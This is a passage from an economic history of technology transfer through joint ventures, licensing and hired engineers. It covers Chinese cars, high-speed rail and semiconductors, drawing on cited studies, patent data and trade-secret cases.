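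Whether a foreign carmaker shares ownership with a Chinese partner may not matter much for the rest of the industry. *China's Joint Venture Policy and the International Transfer of Technology* (Jiang, Keller and colleagues, 2019), which summarizes an earlier version of the research, attributes about a tenth of Chinese firms' productivity growth to joint ventures and another tenth to wholly foreign-owned companies. It also reports that the ventures were about 30% more productive than other Chinese firms, and that their Chinese owners had a smaller advantage. Foreign firms wanted their ventures to do well but had no similar reason to help the Chinese partner, which could one day compete with them.

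### What the foreign side lost

American firms entered these ventures willingly, knowing that technology would leak. In *The Dynamics of Technology Transfer*, Choi, Cui and colleagues (2025) ask whether that was good for the United States as well as for the firms. They quote a former Tesla executive who said of investment in China that one American company wins and doesn't mind if all its American competitors lose.

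Choi and colleagues found that four years after forming a first joint venture, the Chinese partner's sales were 27% higher than those of similar firms without one, and its patents had moved closer to the foreign partner's fields of technology. Chinese firms outside the ventures also grew faster in industries that received more foreign investment. American firms in the same industries did worse. Where foreign companies' sales in China had grown by one percentage point more, relative to the industry's size, an American firm's sales grew by 0.11 percentage points less between 1999 and 2012. It also invested less and spent less on research. This is a correlation, and industries that moved to China may already have been in trouble at home. Choi and colleagues tried to allow for this by using Japanese and Korean investment in India, which should reflect the appeal of cheaper locations and not anything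 particular to America and China, and the estimated effects were larger.

They then built a model of the two economies. Each industry has a leading American firm and a smaller one, and only the leader can form a joint venture. The venture gives the leader cheap labour, easier access to Chinese buyers and payment from its partner for the technology. The leader knows that its partner will also become a stronger rival, so it forms the venture only if the gains outweigh that loss. But it ignores the harm the new rival does to the smaller American firm, so leaders form more joint ventures than would be best for the United States.

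In the model, a ban starting in 1999 on American joint ventures in China would have raised American welfare by 1.2%, equivalent to a permanent 1.2% increase in consumption. The leading firms' profits would have been 22% lower and the smaller firms' 4.9% higher. Real wages in the United States would have risen by 2.9% because more production would have stayed there. Chinese welfare would have fallen by 10.3% because Chinese firms would have caught up much more slowly, even though they would have done more research.

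A ban that started in 2025 would have lowered American welfare instead. The technology gap between the two countries is now much smaller, so there is less left to leak, and American firms would lose the Chinese market and cheap labour for little in return. In a version of the model where leaders had to compensate the smaller firms for their losses, leaders formed far fewer ventures and a ban was harmful.

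The 1.2% figure is less certain than the finding that rivals suffered. It comes from a model with two countries and two types of firm in each, and it depends on the smaller American firms selling a meaningful amount. If their only role is to keep the leader from raising its prices, as many models assume, the leader bears all the losses from the leak, and it is unclear whether there are too many joint ventures. The reasoning still applies to any industry in which a leader can sell know-how that its domestic competitors also depend on. The question for a government is whether the firms that decide to share a technology will also bear the resulting losses.

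### Electric cars and the reversal

China's main success in cars came in electric vehicles, much of it outside the joint ventures. *Industrial Policy Without Illusions*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that this success came despite the joint-venture policy, which had failed over decades to make the state firms competitive. One reason so much of it happened outside the ventures, according to Lu and Ma's *How Local China Built the EV Boom*, is that central regulations and the established state firms shut most local governments out of the profitable ventures, so those governments allied with private companies instead. Bai and colleagues class both Geely and BYD, now two of China's best-known carmakers, as firms without a joint-venture partner.

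The ventures may still have helped, since private firms could hire people the ventures had trained and buy from suppliers that had learned to serve them. Nobody has measured how much they helped. Electric cars also replaced the engine and gearbox, where the old leaders had the longest experience, with batteries and software, where their lead was much smaller.

Western carmakers have now begun to get technology from Chinese ones. On 23 July 2026 Ford and Geely announced a joint venture at Ford's factory near Valencia in Spain. China Money Network's *Chinese Carmakers Forge Partnerships in European Factories* (2026) reports that Ford will hold 66% and Geely 34%, and that from 2028 the plant is due to make two Geely electric SUVs, a new Ford Bronco and a Ford crossover that the two companies will develop together. Geely contributes batteries, software and a Chinese supply chain, while Ford contributes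 the factory, its workers, its dealers and a brand that European buyers know.

In August Geely was offering other carmakers what it called "reverse joint ventures", in which its technology and staff would help them develop cars faster, according to The Drive (2026). Stellantis, the owner of Peugeot and Fiat, went further with Leapmotor, a Chinese electric-car start-up. In October it began building Leapmotor's B10 at its plant in Zaragoza, which Global Times' *China, Europe drive deeper automotive cooperation* (2026) says had been running at about half capacity. On 20 November Leapmotor agreed to help Opel, another Stellantis brand, develop a new vehicle, in a deal that Gasgoo's *European Automakers Begin Paying for Chinese Car-Making Technology* (2026) values at €100 million.

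That payment came forty-three years after the Beijing Jeep venture. A government that trades market access for technology may have to wait that long before its firms sell technology back, though the policy may not be what led to the Chinese sales. The gap does not measure how long catching up takes, because the Chinese firms now selling know-how did not start in 1983, and they overtook in a different kind of car.

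The European deals also differ in how much they transfer. The Zaragoza deal uses a Chinese design, the B10, to fill spare capacity in a Stellantis factory. Opel is paying for engineering help, which is closer to what China wanted from its foreign partners in 1994. Building in Europe also lets Chinese carmakers avoid tariffs, much as kit assembly did for Western firms in China. Soh Weiming, a car industry veteran interviewed in *Europe's bet on Chinese EV joint ventures may be solving yesterday's problem* (Xu, 2026), expects Chinese carmakers to set up plants across Europe and keep their secrets. If Soh is right, Spanish workers will assemble foreign models and learn little about designing their own, much like workers in Beijing and Shanghai in the 1980s.

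## Licensing and high-speed rail in China

Before 2004 no Chinese factory was mass-producing trains that ran faster than 200 km/h. In October 2010 CSR Sifang, a state-owned train maker in Qingdao, put into service a 350 km/h train that it described as its own. Volkswagen's Chinese partners took 15 to 22 years to go from joint venture to cars under their own brands. Foreign companies in both industries traded technology for market access, but in rail one ministry effectively placed all the orders, and it bought the know-how in the same contracts as the trains.

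### The 2004 programme

The Ministry of Railways had long run the industry as a closed system that included planning, factories, research institutes and universities. In 2000 it separated the train factories into two state-owned groups, CSR and CNR, but kept control of the industry. According to Barrett's *Chinese High Speed Rail Leapfrog Development* (2014), a ministry spokesman later said that China might have needed more than a decade to develop high-speed trains on its own. The ministry chose instead to import the technology and improve on it.

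On 17 June 2004 China's Ministry of Railways invited bids for trains that could run at 200 km/h. A foreign company could take part only if it had signed an agreement to transfer technology to a Chinese train maker. It also had to offer a competitive price, pass on later improvements and let the finished trains carry a Chinese brand.

Two Japanese makers, Hitachi and Nippon Sharyo, refused to sell their technology. Kawasaki Heavy Industries agreed, over the objections of other Japanese companies. Siemens asked for 350 million yuan per train and €390 million for the technology, and left as many as 50 points of the tender unanswered. In late August the ministry awarded contracts to Kawasaki, Alstom of France and Bombardier of Canada, and DW's *Germany Loses out in Chinese Railway Upgrade* (2004) reported that no German bid had succeeded. Siemens bid again in 2005 in the next round, which was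 for faster trains. According to Chen and Tang, it cut its price to 250 million yuan per train and its technology fee to €80 million. That November it won an order for 60 trains designed for 300 km/h.

Foreign companies accepted these terms because the market was so large. Alstom expected China to order 1,000 such trains over the next decade, compared with about 120 in Europe, according to Alstom's *From Savigliano to Changchun* (2006).

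Alstom's contract, signed on 10 October 2004, covered 60 trains, worth €620 million, and seven key technologies. Alstom would deliver three trains complete and six as kits for assembly in China. Its partners would build the other 51, with a local share that reached 65% in the last batch, according to Fondazione Italia Cina (2011). Each technology had a named recipient. One factory learned to make car bodies and bogies (the wheeled frames under the carriages), another the control systems, and a third the motors. Kawasaki's contract, signed the same month, also split 60 trains into three, six and 51. Unlike in the early car ventures, kits made up only a tenth of each order, and the contracts specified the local production that would follow.

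The contracts covered joint adaptation of the foreign design to Chinese conditions, access to blueprints and manufacturing instructions, and training for engineers. They did not include the principles behind the designs or the supporting data. Lin, Qin and Xie (2016), in *International Technology Transfer and Domestic Innovation*, write that Chinese engineers learned "the how but not the why" of building trains, so they had to reverse-engineer a train before they could develop a new version. The ministry checked whether the Chinese firms had mastered what they received and refused to pay for trains if the transfer had failed.

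Kawasaki also set up an engineering company with Sifang in February 2005. Each owned 39%, and one of the company's aims was to hire Chinese engineers, according to Kawasaki's *Joint Venture for Rolling Stock Engineering Company in China* (2005). The programme therefore combined licences with joint ventures and training.

| Date | Step | Speed | Years since contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2004 | Alstom and Kawasaki sign | 200 km/h | 0 |
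| 2007 | Trains of Kawasaki's design (CRH2) enter service | 200–250 km/h | 3 |
| December 2007 | CSR starts making a faster train | up to 350 km/h | 3 |
| October 2010 | CSR's CRH380A enters service | 350 km/h | 6 |
| 2015 | Chinese makers launch a train built to Chinese standards | 350 km/h | 11 |
| December 2026 | The CR450 design passes its final review | 400 km/h | 22 |

Domestic competition encouraged the move to higher speeds. Sifang had licensed a 200 km/h train, and it had to develop one for more than 300 km/h to keep winning orders against CNR's factory in Changchun.

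China took three, six or eleven years to catch up, depending on how catching up is defined. These figures understate the length of the process because they start from the contract, and the contracts sped up an effort that was already more than ten years old. A state research plan for 1991–95 included trains approaching high speed, and before 2004 the ministry had built a fast line between Qinhuangdao and Shenyang and a Chinese-designed train, the China Star.

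### What the patents show

*Does foreign technology transfer spur domestic innovation?* (Lin, Qin and Xie, 2021) uses the programme to measure how imported technology affects local invention. Firms usually receive foreign technology when they are already improving, which makes cause and effect hard to separate. In this case, however, a new minister, Liu Zhijun, abruptly decided to import it because existing lines were overcrowded.

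In the 2016 version of the study, Lin and colleagues took descriptions of the imported technologies from railway yearbooks and matched their keywords to patent classes. They treated the 25 cities with CSR or CNR factories as the receiving cities and counted patent applications by city, class and year from 1996.

Chinese patenting was growing fast everywhere, so a simple before-and-after comparison would credit the imports with too much. These are the average patents per city:

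| Cities and technologies | 2004 | 2010 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Receiving cities, transferred technologies | 63 | 384 | 6.1 times |
| Receiving cities, other technologies | 1,604 | 5,759 | 3.6 times |
| Other cities, transferred technologies | 12 | 53 | 4.5 times |
| Other cities, other technologies | 243 | 858 | 3.5 times |

In the receiving cities, the growth factor for transferred technologies was 1.7 times the one for other technologies. In the other cities it was 1.3 times, which shows that these fields were growing faster even where no factory had received anything. Dividing 1.7 by 1.3 leaves an advantage of roughly a third for the receiving cities. Lin and colleagues made the same comparison with every year of data, using the equation

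ln *P* = β · *R* · *T* · *A* + other terms + ε

Here *P* is the number of patents in a given city, class and year. *R* is 1 for receiving cities, *T* is 1 for transferred technologies and *A* is 1 for years after 2004. The other terms allow for each pair of these conditions and for differences between cities, years and technologies. The estimate of β was 0.423, which they report as a 42% increase. (An increase of 0.423 in a logarithm is strictly nearer 53%.)

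Excluding patents from CSR and CNR companies reduced the gain to about 20%, and also excluding the ministry's 1,172 certified suppliers hardly changed it. Firms outside the programme had therefore gained too. The railway groups' own patents tended to cover modest changes to a product's shape or structure, as one would expect from engineers adapting someone else's design.

Outside firms gained almost only in the 63 cities where universities had patented in related fields before the transfer. In the other cities, the overall gain was about as large, but almost all of it came from the direct recipients. This fits the idea of absorptive capacity, although those 63 cities may also have been stronger in research generally. The published article adds that nearby firms' productivity and revenue also rose, and that technological similarity mattered more than links between suppliers and customers.

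As a check, Lin and colleagues ran 100 trials that treated other, randomly chosen patent classes as if they had received the technology, and only three showed a significant gain. But the factories that got the blueprints also got large orders for trains, and in 2008 the science ministry joined the programme with nearly 10 billion yuan and a network of 25 universities. The extra work and money would have led engineers to file more patents even without foreign blueprints. Leaving out the suppliers removes only part of this problem, so the 42% is better read as the effect of the whole programme than of the licences alone.

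### Why rail caught up faster than cars

Chen and Tang think the difference was coordination. In 2005 the ministry took purchasing away from the regional railway bureaus, which left foreign train makers with a single customer. It allowed three Chinese factories to make high-speed trains and made them compete on technical targets. It also left them a net profit margin of about 15%, which paid for research. Trains from the factory that worked with Alstom had recurring fractures in the wheel-rail system, and professors at Southwest Jiaotong University helped the factory's engineers model and fix the problem.

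No agency had that kind of authority over cars. Between 1994 and 2014, about 120 Chinese carmakers competed with one another for foreign technology, which gave foreign companies more bargaining power. Local governments ignored central plans, and the city of Wuhu set up the carmaker Chery in secret. In 2009, nearly half of the carmakers with Chinese brands were losing money and had little to spend on research.

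The two industries also differed in other ways, and with only two cases it is hard to tell which difference mattered most. Having a single buyer improved the terms, since Siemens cut its technology fee by about 80%. Better terms get a country more documents and training for its money, but do not by themselves give it engineers who can use them.

Guaranteed demand also helped. China's fleet of high-speed trains grew from 285 in 2009 to 3,241 in 2020, so the factories could spread their development costs and learn from long production runs. China's state-owned carmakers had a huge market too, but they could survive on their share of the joint ventures' profits. The rail contracts put Chinese brands on the trains and gave Chinese factories most of the work, so a train maker had to improve its own product to win the next order.

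Existing engineering skill may have mattered even more than the orders. The Chinese partners in the car ventures had started with almost no experience of designing passenger cars, but by 2004 the railway industry had 33 factories and other companies within CSR and CNR, specialised research institutes and a fast train of its own design, the China Star. It understood most of the technology and lacked the last part. Chen and Tang treat the China Star as evidence of the ministry's power, but it is also evidence of engineering skill.

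Chen and Tang also argue that such a policy needs a strong lead agency to succeed. China's electric carmakers complicate that claim, since many developed under rival local governments, but Chen and Tang limit their comparison to petrol and diesel cars, where the policy failed. Their evidence strongly supports the claim that coordination sped up the transfer in rail, but it is weaker support for the claim that coordination was necessary.

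### Were the later trains copies?

Kawasaki's complaint was about where China could use the technology. *Did China steal Japan's high-speed train?* (Fitzpatrick, 2013) quotes Harada Takuma, who worked on the project, as saying that the licence limited the technology to use inside China and that the company had felt safe because it had a legal agreement. CSR ended the partnership in 2008 and then began offering the technology for export. China's ambitions were already public in March 2006, when Liu Zhijun said that the Beijing–Shanghai line would use Chinese technology that absorbed some foreign elements (Taipei Times, 2006).

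In July 2011, days after that line opened, Kawasaki threatened to act if Chinese patent applications abroad broke the contracts, according to The Japan Times' *China claims its rail tech superior to Japan's* (2011). The ministry's spokesman, Wang Yongping, replied that China had developed everything it was trying to patent. Under patent law the Chinese firms could not patent what Kawasaki had given them, but they could patent their own later inventions, so the dispute was over which of the two the applications covered.

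Wang pointed to differences between the CRH380A and the CRH2, the train Sifang had made under Kawasaki's licence. The CRH380A had more than 15% less air resistance at the front. Its derailment factor, a measure of how close the wheels are to climbing off the rail, was 0.13, compared with 0.73 for the CRH2, according to Eco-Business' *China rejects Japan's rail patents claims*. These were the ministry's own figures, and they show that Sifang had improved the train but not that it had designed a new one from scratch. Outside experts cited in Knowledge at Wharton's *China's awkward quest for bullet train technology* said that the two trains used the same underlying technology. The CRH380A also had 9,600 kilowatts of power, twice as much as the foreign models, which helps explain its speed.

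In 2010 the ministry acknowledged that its new trains came from learning and "re-innovating" foreign technology, according to Planetizen's *Chinese HSR Producers Accused of Copying Technology* (2010). The CRH380A is best described as a derivative that Sifang had substantially improved. Sifang's right to export it depended on the contract. Kawasaki had dropped its plan to sue by April 2013. That July Cao Jianlin, a vice-minister of science and technology, said that Chinese firms had paid for the transfer and that Kawasaki should have sued if it believed they had copied its technology, according to CNIPA's *IPR Fears Won't Derail Bullet Train Exports*. But a company may drop even a good case against a state-owned firm if winning looks difficult or if it hopes for further business.

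Alstom's managers also gave differing accounts of the technology transfer. Barrett quotes the company's Asia-Pacific head as saying that around 90% of China's high-speed technology came from foreign partnerships or equipment. Alstom's chief executive, Patrick Kron, claimed in 2011 that the company, unlike Siemens and Kawasaki, had avoided giving up key technology. But Alstom's 2004 contract had covered seven key technologies.

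The harshest account is *Heading Off Track*, by the Washington think tank ITIF, which accuses China of forcing companies to hand over technology in breach of WTO rules. It says that CRRC, formed by the merger of CSR and CNR, has about 95% of the Chinese high-speed market but innovates less than its foreign rivals. The report is a work of advocacy and urges governments to shut Chinese rail firms out of public contracts. It also cites an estimate by UNIFE, the European rail suppliers' association, that the share of China's rail market open to foreign firms fell from 63% in 2009–11 to 17% in 2017–19. UNIFE represents companies that want access to that market, but CRRC's dominance is consistent with the estimate.

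"Forced" is harder to justify, because Hitachi and Nippon Sharyo refused to sell their technology, and Siemens missed the first round and still got a contract. But refusing meant giving up the largest market in the world, and it did not protect a company if a competitor agreed to sell. When Kawasaki sold, it collected the fee, while the other Japanese makers also had to compete with the stronger Chinese rival.

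### The trains China builds now

Foreign companies lost the market gradually. Siemens supplied the traction parts, bogies and control system for another 350 km/h train on the Beijing–Shanghai line, and a later Siemens data sheet lists more than 400 trains in China with its technology and 300 more on order. Bombardier won an order for 80 trains designed for 380 km/h through its Chinese joint venture. The Progressive Policy Institute, an American think tank, put the overseas share of parts in China's fastest trains at about 15% around the time the CRH380A appeared.

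Some CRH380A trains had traction inverters from Hitachi, while others had inverters from a CSR company. Inverters control the current to the motors and depend on a power semiconductor called an IGBT, which only foreign firms had supplied. CSR later developed a high-power version with its suppliers. Even after Sifang could design and assemble a whole train, replacing its specialised foreign parts remained a separate task.

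The trains launched in 2015, now called Fuxing, follow Chinese technical standards and run at 350 km/h. Their successor, the CR450, is designed to run at 400 km/h. On 5 December 2026 the national railway operator announced that it had finalised the design after 70 tests of the complete train and 600,000 km of trial running, according to Xinhua's *China completes design finalization of world's fastest high-speed train* (2026). One prototype had reached 453 km/h.

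People's Daily's *CR450动车组完成设计定型 全球最快高铁列车迈向量产* (2026) reports that the CR450 has 22% less running resistance and weighs 10% less than before, and that at 400 km/h it uses about as much energy as the current model at 350. It still needs a type certificate and a manufacturing licence before series production can begin. The operator speaks of innovation across the whole industrial chain, but neither Xinhua nor People's Daily gives a figure for imported parts.

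## Licences and hired engineers in semiconductors

Chinese engineers could assemble a complete high-speed train while its motors still depended on a foreign power chip. Chips are harder to copy than trains because so much of the knowledge is in how to make them. A chip factory, or fab, builds circuits layer by layer on silicon discs called wafers, and one bad step can ruin the chips. The yield, or share of chips that work, may be as low as 10% early in a product's life, and experience can raise it above 90%, according to *Learning-by-Doing Spillovers in the Semiconductor Industry* (Irwin and Klenow, 1994). Bown and Wang (2024) put the cost of a new fab at about $20 billion.

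Chipmakers name each generation of their manufacturing process after a length, which was once the width of the finest lines in the circuit and is now mostly a label. The best fabs went from 10 microns (thousandths of a millimetre) in 1971 to "2 nanometres" (millionths of a millimetre) in 2025. The generations come in a fixed order with known dates, so the gap between a leader and a follower is easier to measure than in cars or trains.

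*Industrial Policy in the Global Semiconductor Sector* (Goldberg, Juhász and colleagues, 2024) looks at how each major producer got started and finds no country outside the United States that built a chip industry without substantial foreign technology.

### Taiwan and the RCA licence

Taiwan set up a government laboratory, the Industrial Technology Research Institute (ITRI), in 1973. It started with 400 employees, ten of whom had doctorates, according to Asterisk's *The Institute Behind Taiwan's Chip Dominance*. The National Academies' *Taiwan's Industrial Technology Research Institute* traces ITRI's strategy to talks between its founder, Y.S. Sun, and Pan Wen-yuan, an engineer at the American electronics company RCA.

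ITRI wanted to learn the whole process and prove it in a demonstration factory that sold chips on the world market, rather than buy a turnkey plant built by a supplier and handed over ready to run. According to Taiwan Insight's *A Short History of Semiconductor Technology in Taiwan* (2024), some officials and Chinese-American engineers objected that the government should create good conditions for firms and stay out of manufacturing.

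Fourteen companies were candidates to supply the technology. Robert Tsao, who later ran the chip maker that came out of the project, said in an oral history for the Computer History Museum (2012) that RCA was the most advanced of them in CMOS, a low-power type of circuit that most chips use today. ITRI signed the licence on 5 March 1976 and sent 19 engineers to RCA the next month, Taiwan Today reports. Business Next puts the number at 35 to 40 people, trained for six to twelve months, so the 19 may be only the first group.

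RCA licensed a mature 7.5-micron process to ITRI while the best American fabs were moving to 3 microns. Intel, the leading American chip maker, had introduced 10-micron chips in 1971 and 6-micron chips in 1974, so the licensed process was two to five years old when Taiwan got it. The demonstration plant went well, and in 1980 ITRI spun off United Microelectronics Corporation (UMC). ITRI had learned the process, but it was still well behind the leading American and Japanese firms, which went on to 1.5-micron CMOS after the transfer.

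Taiwan closed more of the gap through its own research in the 1980s, and in 1987 its government founded a second company, TSMC. Its founding head, Morris Chang, had spent 25 years at Texas Instruments, according to the South China Morning Post's *Taiwan became top chip manufacturer with US help. Can it stay there?* TSMC made chips only for other companies to sell, and Goldberg and colleagues credit much of its later strength to close work with those customers and with equipment suppliers. In 2018, 42 years after the RCA licence, it began volume production at 7 nanometres, about a year before Intel sold chips made with its comparable process in quantity. The licence and the training gave Taiwan a working fab in a few years, but it spent most of the remaining four decades building up knowledge that nobody could have sold it.

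### Samsung and memory chips

Samsung took about nine years to catch up with the leading makers of DRAM, the standard working memory of computers, after deciding to enter the business in 1983. It licensed the design of a 64-kilobit chip from Micron, a young American company, and got help with the manufacturing process from Sharp of Japan. By the end of that year it had a working chip, about four years after the first 64-kilobit chips went on sale. Samsung also opened a laboratory in California, staffed it partly with Korean engineers who had trained and worked in America, and paid Japanese engineers to consult.

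The other Korean conglomerates did much the same. Goldberg and colleagues cite a count of 22 technology alliances between the three largest chip makers and foreign firms in 1983–85 alone, and each of the three also bought companies in the United States. The government paid for most of Korea's semiconductor research through the 1980s. Most of the foreign help was American. Japanese firms shared much less because they expected the Koreans to become competitors. By 1988–89 Samsung was one of the six largest producers of the 1-megabit chip, and the other five were Japanese. In 1992 it had a 64-megabit chip as early as any other firm.

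Irwin and Klenow's results suggest one reason Samsung could do this so much faster than Taiwan. They found that experience with one generation of DRAM did little to lower the cost of the next. A leader therefore started each generation with less of an advantage than its past output would suggest, and a newcomer with enough money could skip ahead. Samsung had the money because it was part of a large conglomerate. DRAM is a standard product that buyers will take from anyone at the right price, so Samsung did not have to win the trust of chip designers as TSMC did.

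American willingness to sell mattered in both places. Goldberg and colleagues point out that Japan, Korea and Taiwan were American Cold War allies and that US antitrust policy had pushed firms to license their technology, neither of which China could count on.

### Mainland China

China began trying to build a chip industry in the 1960s and sought technology from foreign partners from the 1980s, with poor results. Goldberg and colleagues favour the political scientist John Minnich's explanation that, until the 2010s, China mostly put chips into goods for export and had little final demand of its own. On this account, it could not offer foreign chip makers a market valuable enough for them to share their technology, as the railway ministry could offer foreign train makers.

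So China relied more on hiring. Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC), founded in Shanghai in 2000 by a veteran of Texas Instruments, recruited heavily from TSMC. It was making 28-nanometre chips in 2015, about four years after TSMC. Liang Mong-song, who had held senior research posts at TSMC before moving to Samsung, joined SMIC as co-chief executive in 2017. The Fab's *Technology Transfer*, a chapter in an unsigned online book that lists no sources, reports industry estimates that several dozen former TSMC engineers followed him. SMIC reached 14 nanometres in 2019 and 7 nanometres by 2022.

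SMIC was about four years behind TSMC both before and after Liang arrived, so the dates only partly support the common view that credits him with SMIC's catching up. Keeping the gap constant was still an achievement, because each generation is harder than the last and several established firms gave up at this point. Hiring a prominent engineer did not always work. Chiang Shang-yi, once TSMC's research chief and Liang's mentor, became head of a $20 billion start-up in Wuhan in 2019. According to The Fab, the project collapsed with contractors unpaid, and he left the next year.

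ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT), founded in Hefei in 2016, makes DRAM. It started from the patents and technical files of Qimonda, a German memory maker that went bankrupt in 2009, and hired experienced engineers from abroad. It began selling 19-nanometre-class chips in 2019, about three years after Samsung's first chips of that class.

The clearest example of licensing began in 2016, when AMD, one of the two main owners of rights to the x86 processor design used in most servers, formed two ventures with a Chinese investment company. AMD held 51% of the venture that owned the licensed designs, and the Chinese side controlled the one that turned them into products, later known as Hygon. The Fab gives AMD's price as $293 million plus royalties. By 2018 Hygon was shipping a server chip almost identical to one AMD had released the year before, but with Chinese encryption standards instead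 of American ones.

That one-year lag is the shortest of the mainland Chinese cases, but it applies to a chip's design, and the deal did not teach any Chinese fab how to make the chip. Hygon got a finished processor design, and AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, said the partners received only the first generation and none of the underlying source code. In June 2019 the US government put Hygon on its Entity List, which bars American firms from supplying listed companies without special permission, and AMD passed on no later generations.

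### The trade-secret cases

TSMC sued SMIC in California in December 2003, alleging that SMIC had hired more than a hundred TSMC employees and asked some of them to bring confidential documents. SMIC settled in 2005 for $175 million. TSMC sued again in 2006, arguing that SMIC was still using its secrets, and won a jury verdict in November 2009. SMIC then agreed to pay another $200 million and to give TSMC shares and warrants amounting to about 10% of the company. SMIC's founder resigned, but the company kept its fabs and staff.

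In 2016 UMC agreed to develop DRAM for Fujian Jinhua, a Chinese state-backed start-up, and engineers who had left Micron's Taiwanese subsidiary for UMC took Micron files with them. A Taiwanese court convicted UMC and three of its employees in 2020. The same year UMC pleaded guilty in the United States and paid a $60 million fine, and it later settled with Micron. Jinhua went to trial, and in February 2024 an American judge acquitted it for lack of proof. But the US government had already restricted exports to Jinhua by putting it on the Entity List in October 2018. Within weeks, American equipment makers had withdrawn their engineers and work at Jinhua's new fab had almost stopped.

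In February 2025 a trial court in Seoul sentenced a former Samsung manager to seven years in prison for passing CXMT information about Samsung's 18-nanometre DRAM process. That December prosecutors charged ten people in a related case and alleged that one engineer had copied hundreds of process steps by hand before leaving Samsung.

Damages and prison terms may deter the next engineer, but none of these rulings recovered the know-how. TSMC waited almost six years from its first complaint to a verdict, longer than SMIC's lag. Collecting damages across a border can also be impossible. ASML, the Dutch maker of chipmaking machines, won an $845 million judgment against a former engineer in 2019. He filed for bankruptcy and continues to work in Beijing with government support, according to Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (2025).

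### What a hired engineer carries

The handwritten list in the Samsung case gives the steps, their order, and the temperature and duration of each, which is the part of the knowledge that someone can write down. An engineer also remembers what the company tried and abandoned, so the new employer can avoid repeating those failures. Experienced people can look at a pattern of faults on a wafer and guess which machine caused it.

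Much of the rest is specific to one fab. *Process Innovation and Learning by Doing in Semiconductor Manufacturing* found that yields improved through deliberate work by engineers, not just through higher volume, and that some of what the engineers learned applied only at the site where they had developed the process. A firm loses that part when it moves the process to another fab. Views differ on how much this matters. Irwin and Klenow quote IBM engineers who said that a yield gain at one IBM plant quickly reached the others, including across the Atlantic. They also quote a study of Japanese chip makers that found such gains only partly transferable between plants. IBM's plants shared managers, records and similar equipment, and they compared results regularly. An engineer who joins a competitor no longer has those links and may have to work with different equipment.

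In *Knowledge Transfers from Multinational to Domestic Firms*, Jennifer Poole (2013) studied ordinary job moves using Brazilian records that link workers to their employers. When people left multinationals for Brazilian firms, their new colleagues' wages rose, which suggests that the newcomers made those colleagues more productive. The effect was larger when the newcomers were highly skilled. It was also larger when the existing staff were highly skilled, as Cohen and Levinthal's idea of absorptive capacity would predict.

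*Productivity Spillovers across Firms through Worker Mobility* (Stoyanov and Zubanov, 2012) found that Danish manufacturing firms that hired from more productive firms became more productive a year later, and that the gain lasted for several years. The gain was about 0.35% a year for the average firm, and larger when the new hires were better educated or had stayed longer in their old jobs.

A gain of 0.35% a year is tiny compared with the gap between SMIC and TSMC. Neither study covered a company that hired dozens of specialists from the world leader to build one process, so they are weak evidence of how much Liang's team contributed. They show that knowledge moves with ordinary employees and spreads further when the recipients are skilled, but the productivity figures can't fully separate that knowledge from the hires' own ability.

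### Learning from one's own output and from others'

Irwin and Klenow set out to measure how much chip makers learn by producing. They had quarterly shipments by 32 firms for DRAM generations from 4 kilobits to 16 megabits, covering 1974 to 1992, and the average market price of each. They had no data on costs, which firms keep secret, so they worked these out from competition theory. If firms choose how much to produce knowing what their competitors are doing, a firm's price and cost are related by

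*c* = *p* (1 − *s*/ε)

where *p* is the market price, *s* the firm's market share and ε the sensitivity of demand to price, which they took to be 1.8. A firm with 18% of the market then has costs equal to 90% of the price. The cost here is net of what the firm expects to save later from the experience it gains now, because a chip maker may sell cheaply at first in order to learn.

They then assumed that cost falls with experience, and that experience is a weighted sum of output:

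*E* = own output + *a* · (output of other firms in the same country) + *b* · (output of firms abroad)

A firm learns only from its own output if *a* and *b* are both zero, and equally from every firm's output worldwide if both are one. Costs fell by about 20% each time experience doubled. The estimates averaged 0.28 for *a* and 0.32 for *b*, so a firm learned about a third as much from a chip made by another firm as from one of its own, with no detectable difference between domestic and foreign firms. Gruber (1998), in *Learning by Doing and Spillovers*, found that makers of EPROMs, another kind of memory chip, also learned mostly from their own output and about equally from domestic and foreign competitors. Unlike Irwin and Klenow, he found that learning carried over strongly between generations of chips.

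Goldberg and colleagues brought the question up to date with processors and other logic chips, using 17,089 survey responses from companies that had bought wafers from foundries between 2004 and 2019. Their result depends heavily on what they allow a foundry to learn from:

| A foundry can learn from | Fall in cost when experience doubles |
|---|---|
| Its own output of the same generation | 4.5% |
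| Its output of other generations as well | 12.4% |
| Foreign foundries as well | 22.3% |

The figure rises because of how followers enter the market. Taiwan and Japan started 90-nanometre production at high prices, which then fell quickly. China came in later at a much lower price, which fell slowly. The full model attributes that low starting price to learning from the others, whereas an estimate based only on China's own output would suggest that it had learned almost nothing. In the full model, foundries learned 0.14 times as much from a wafer made abroad as from one made at home.

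Suppose the world has made 100 million wafers of some generation and the leader made 60 million of them. If each wafer made by others adds 0.14 as much experience as one of a firm's own, the leader's experience is 60 + 0.14 × 40, or about 66 million wafers. A newcomer that has made none starts with 0.14 × 100 = 14 million. Goldberg and colleagues estimate that cost varies with experience to the power −0.36, so the newcomer's cost is (66/14)^0.36, or about 1.75 times the leader's. The newcomer benefits from other firms' experience before it makes a chip, but its costs are still much too high to compete without help. Subsidies or protected customers can sustain it until its own production lowers those costs enough, and every government that built a chip industry offered one or the other.

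The spillover estimate is somewhat uncertain, partly because a low entry price can also come from government subsidies in a new fab's first years. Goldberg and colleagues cannot rule that out, though they saw the same pattern in several countries. Their data identify only the country a wafer came from, so they treat each country as one firm. Their definition of "learning" also includes buying better machines from suppliers who have improved them by working with the leaders.

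If that last channel accounts for much of the total, borders matter a great deal once a government closes them. Both data sets end before the United States and its allies imposed broad restrictions on chipmaking equipment, so they describe a period in which most chip makers could buy the same tools. Goldberg and colleagues warn that firms can cut a country off from the spillovers.

### Years behind the leader

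The lags in this table are the year in which a follower reached a level minus the year in which the leader did.

| Date | What the follower had | When the leader had it | Lag in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1976 | ITRI licenses a 7.5-micron process | 1971–74 (Intel) | 2–5 |
| 1983 | Samsung, 64-kilobit DRAM | 1979 | 4 |
| 1986 | Samsung, 1-megabit DRAM | 1985 | 1 |
| 1992 | Samsung, 64-megabit DRAM | 1992 | 0 |
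| 2015 | SMIC, 28 nanometres | 2011 (TSMC) | 4 |
| 2019 | SMIC, 14 nanometres | 2015 (TSMC, 16 nanometres) | 4 |
| 2019 | CXMT, 19-nanometre-class DRAM | 2016 (Samsung) | 3 |
| 2022 | SMIC, 7 nanometres | 2018 (TSMC) | 4 |
| 2025 | SMIC's N+3 process | 2020 (TSMC's N6) | 5 |

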